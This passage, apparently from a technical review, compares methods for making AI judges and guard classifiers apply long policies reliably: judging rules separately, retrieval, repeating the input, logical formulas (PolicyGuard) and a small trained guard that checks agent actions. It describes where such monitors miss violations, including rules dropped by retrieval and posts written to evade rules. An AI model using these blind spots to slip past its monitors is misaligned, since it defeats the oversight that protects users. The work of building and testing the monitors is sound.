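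In the same experiment, judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This is partly because more than half of each judge's bill was for text it wrote, and it wrote about every criterion with either method. The texts under review were mostly short, so the increase would be larger for long transcripts.

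Those extra calls did not consistently improve accuracy. The researchers tested both methods with three judges on nine datasets that averaged 2 to 10 criteria per text. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, accuracy was equivalent to within five percentage points. The two clearest differences, about six points each, favoured judging all the criteria together. Per-rule judging is therefore hard to justify for a short list of independent criteria. The evidence for it is better when a weaker model applies a long policy. For example, per-rule judging more than doubled gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on SafePyramid.

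### Keeping exceptions with their rules

A judge that sees a rule without its exceptions can reach the wrong verdict. In one SafePyramid case from Zhang and colleagues, a chatbot explains how to use a named person's social media posts without adding that this is not legal advice. A basic rule requires that disclaimer, but an exception waives it because the user has a deadline and is under pressure from an editor. The exception instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve, which the chatbot doesn't do. A judge given only the basic rule would report the missing disclaimer and overlook the actual violation.

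The developer can avoid this by sending each rule with its exceptions, conditions and definitions. This increases the total number of tokens only slightly, because the transcript makes up most of each call. If the linked text doubles every rule to 400 tokens, the 30 calls total 102,000 tokens, 6% more than before. But someone has to identify the links, and if they miss one, the rule and its exception will be separated in every call.

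### Retrieving only the relevant rules

In *retrieval*, a search step selects the rules that seem relevant to a text, and the judge reads only those. With five rules selected, the example takes 4,000 tokens. But if the search misses a relevant rule, the judge does not see it but still returns an ordinary verdict, just as with truncation.

When a search selects the rules a judge sees, the overall detection rate is the share of violations for which the search finds the right rule, multiplied by the judge's detection rate once it has that rule. Suppose a judge detects 70% of violations with the whole policy and 95% with a short selection that includes the right rule. The search then improves detection only if it finds the right rule more than about 74% of the time. When a verdict depends on both a rule and its exception, the search has to find both. If it finds each one 90% of the time, independently,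 it finds both only 81% of the time.

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) tested retrieval on the material under review. They gave GPT-4.1 one company policy at a time and asked whether a contract complied. The model read either the whole contract or only the one, three or five paragraphs that seemed most relevant. Retrieval shortened the input but didn't improve the verdicts. Its best F1 score was 42.5, against 42.2 to 42.9 for the whole contract. Choosing paragraphs with a language model generally worked better than choosing them by similarity of meaning. Finding the rules that apply to a post written to evade them could be harder.

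Developers who use retrieval should always include the most serious rules, retrieve linked rules together and log the identifiers of the rules they send. They can then plant violations to measure how often the search misses each rule.

### Repeating and reordering the rules

Repeating the whole input lets a model process the second copy of the rules with the transcript already available. With a single copy, the causal mask prevents the model from using a later transcript while it processes the rules. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested repetition on seven commercial models answering without reasoning. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th of 50 names, its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the input to the same length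 with full stops did not help, so the gain came from the repeated text.

The benefit mostly disappeared when models reasoned first, with 5 significant gains, 1 loss and no clear difference in the other 22 comparisons. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models often restate parts of the request anyway. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) similarly found that repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy by 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly, but by 0.7 points with default prompts.

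Results on long inputs are weaker. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. Repeating the whole input raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.2% at 4,000 tokens and from 80.0% to 82.3% at 8,000, but accuracy stayed at 72.3% at 16,000. Repeating an input also doubles the memory the model needs for it and quadruples the attention calculations. The paper's own method repeats only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. It scored 73.2% at 16,000 tokens, and in shorter tests it kept most of the benefit with about 60% of the memory.

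Repeating less than the whole input may not help. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither improved nor reduced accuracy on three sets of questions. None of these experiments tested judges with long specifications, so a developer should first try repetition on planted violations. Repetition also uses up space. In the 8,192-token example, if the developer adds a second copy of the rules after the transcript, a cut at the start would leave all 30 rules but only 39% of the transcript.

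Moving an important rule to a better position helps that rule at the expense of whichever rule takes its place. Rotating the order between calls is more useful because the judge no longer misses the same rules every time, so repeated votes can correct its errors. Suppose a judge detects 90% of violations of a rule at the start or end of the list and 60% in the middle, with independent errors across calls. A majority of three votes would detect 65% of violations if the rule were always in the middle, and 92% if each vote put it in a different third of the list. This takes three calls instead of thirty.

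### Scoring one part while the rest stays visible

*Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) showed that judges found fewer translation errors when given a whole document than when given the same document in short segments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of error reports for a typical document, but about 1,000 when it assessed the segments separately. Domhan and Zhu suggest that chat models have learned to give short answers, since 99% of the chat replies they examined were under 516 tokens. A judge listing violations of a long policy may also stop too early.

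Their remedy is to give the judge the full source text and translation but ask about one sentence at a time, so it can still check whether a pronoun or term fits the rest of the document. They tested three models on texts averaging about 100, 500 and 2,700 tokens. The number of reported errors varied much less with text length, especially for GPT-4o, and the judge ranked translation systems more reliably on long texts. Giving the judge five worked examples about as long as the test text helped only slightly.

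For a policy judge, the developer could keep the policy and transcript in the input and ask about one turn at a time. If the example transcript has ten turns, the judge reads about 90,000 tokens. With caching, these cost as much as 11,700 tokens at full price. Unlike chunking, this method keeps the earlier turns that may decide whether a later one breaks a rule. The developer could also ask about one rule at a time with the whole policy in the input, which keeps the policy's exceptions but costs more. Neither method shortens the input, so position bias and long-context degradation can still affect the verdict.

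Domhan and Zhu's method cannot penalise a sentence that the translator left out, because no call evaluates it. A policy judge that scores each turn separately would have the same problem with a rule that requires a warning somewhere in the conversation. Such rules need a separate question about the whole transcript.

### PolicyGuard: computing the verdict from small questions

Malik and colleagues let a language model answer factual questions but leave the final verdict to a program. PolicyGuard prepares each policy once, before it reviews any documents:

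1. A language model divides the policy into separate rules and rewrites each one to describe the harmful effect instead of particular wording.
2. It translates each rule into a logical formula made of simple statements that can be true or false.
3. It writes a question for each statement.
4. The developers test each rule on a passage written to break it. If the system misses the violation, a model repairs the question or the formula.

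In one example, a company objects to confidentiality agreements that cover unmarked information. PolicyGuard asks five questions about a contract:

- A: Does the definition of confidential information include written disclosures?
- B: Must written information carry a confidentiality label?
- C: Does the definition include oral disclosures?
- D: Must someone confirm oral disclosures in writing?
- E: Does the contract waive labelling altogether?

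The program reports a violation if

(A and not B) or (C and not D) or E

Suppose a contract covers both kinds of disclosure and requires labels on documents, but doesn't require written confirmation of conversations. Then A, B and C are true, and D and E are false. This makes the second part of the formula true, so the program reports a violation. The program applies every formula on every run, so it can't skip a rule, however long the list is.

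Malik and colleagues tested the system on 95 policies and five real confidentiality agreements, using decisions that the company's legal team had verified. Direct prompting gave GPT-4.1 one policy and the whole contract. These are averages over the five contracts:

| | Direct prompting | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 68% | 81% |
| Flags that were correct | 31% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 93.4% |
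| Correct in all ten repeated runs | 69.1% | 92.1% |

Calling every contract compliant would have been 86.5% accurate, so the detection rate and the share of correct flags are more informative than accuracy. Direct prompting already judged each rule separately, but most of its flags were wrong, so separating the rules does not help much if each rule remains vague.

Clearer wording accounts for part of the improvement. When GPT-4.1 received the rewritten rule along with the original policy, but no formulas, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%. That is nearly half of the full system's gain, and a developer can get it just by editing the policy.

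The formulas also make corrections more precise. One question asked whether information had to be labeled "at the time of disclosure", a condition that was not in the policy. The reviewers fixed that question without changing the rest of the rule. But a wrong formula gives the same wrong result every time, and a rule the system fails to extract never gets a formula. The test passages would not reveal the missing rule, because the developers write them only for extracted rules.

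PolicyGuard also retrieves relevant contract clauses before it evaluates its true-or-false questions, and the effect of missing a clause depends on the formula. If the search misses the clause that requires labels, B becomes false and the program may raise a false alarm. If it misses the clause that covers oral disclosures, C becomes false and the program may miss a violation. The published test covers only one company and one kind of contract. Rules about tone or good judgement would be harder to turn into true-or-false questions.

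### PolicyGuardBench: training a small classifier

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier, PolicyGuard-4B, to compare one policy with one record of an agent's actions. Its dataset is PolicyGuardBench. Despite the similar names, the project is separate from PolicyGuard.

The researchers started with 733 records of an agent using websites for shopping, maps, software projects and discussion. GPT-4o wrote policies based on the records, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. Checking and removing duplicates left 2,195 policies, which the researchers matched with records to make about 60,000 pairs. People labelled a sample, and a larger model labelled the rest using those labels as examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer "violation" or "no violation".

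| Model | Accuracy | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 69.0% | 26 ms |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 23 ms |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 51 ms |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 305 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 1,238 ms |

Small differences between scores near 90% mean little, because people who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with only 89.8% of the original labels. The gain from training is much larger than that uncertainty. The small model is also fast enough to check an agent's actions before they take effect. In a simulation, it blocked 72% of proposed actions that broke a policy, and the share of tasks the agent completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%.

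Giving PolicyGuard-4B one policy at a time does not ensure that it applies the policy. About 90% of its errors were missed violations. If violations were as common in the test as in the full dataset, it detected about 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of compliant records. It made slightly more errors on records with more than nine steps, and it often missed rules that applied only under certain conditions.

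A classifier that doesn't read the policy may need new labelled examples whenever the rules change. PolicyGuard-4B reads the policy with each record, so it can handle some changes without retraining. Wen and colleagues tested this by leaving one of the five kinds of website out of training. Average accuracy was 90.8% on the unfamiliar sites and 93.3% on the familiar ones. A different kind of agent or policy could still require new data, and the researchers have not tested coding agents or company workflows.

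A trained classifier may not use the policy in its input, as Sadhu and colleagues found when they deleted rules from LPG's input. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reads a whole user-defined policy and lists the identifiers of the violated rules. This avoids a separate call for each rule, but the guard can again overlook rules in a long list. LongRM's training addresses long inputs in general, so it could complement either design.

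### Which remedy suits which setting

Length errors, token budgets and a separate count of unjudged texts are suitable everywhere, because they add almost no overhead and do not change the verdict on any input that fits.

Before releasing a model, a developer can usually afford to judge a few thousand replies one rule at a time, with each rule's exceptions included. Including the whole specification in each call is realistic only for short policies. With OpenAI's Model Spec, making one call for each of the 225 test areas would use about 12.6 million input tokens per reply, which would cost $126 at $10 per million tokens before caching.

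RLAIF requires far more verdicts, so a reasonable compromise is to judge small groups of linked rules together and change the order of the rules between calls. The developer can compare a sample of these verdicts with per-rule verdicts and human labels to find rules that need their own call.

Platforms that screen millions of posts need a cheaper method. If the policy is stable and there is enough labelled data, a small trained classifier is a good choice, both for these platforms and for checking an agent's actions in real time. If the policy changes often, a model that reads a short policy is easier to maintain. Repeating the input may help if that model answers without reasoning.

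PolicyGuard's approach is best for contracts, procurement and other areas where experts can state the conditions precisely and the same rules apply to many documents. Writing and checking the formulas is harder to justify for a policy that changes every week or depends mostly on tone.
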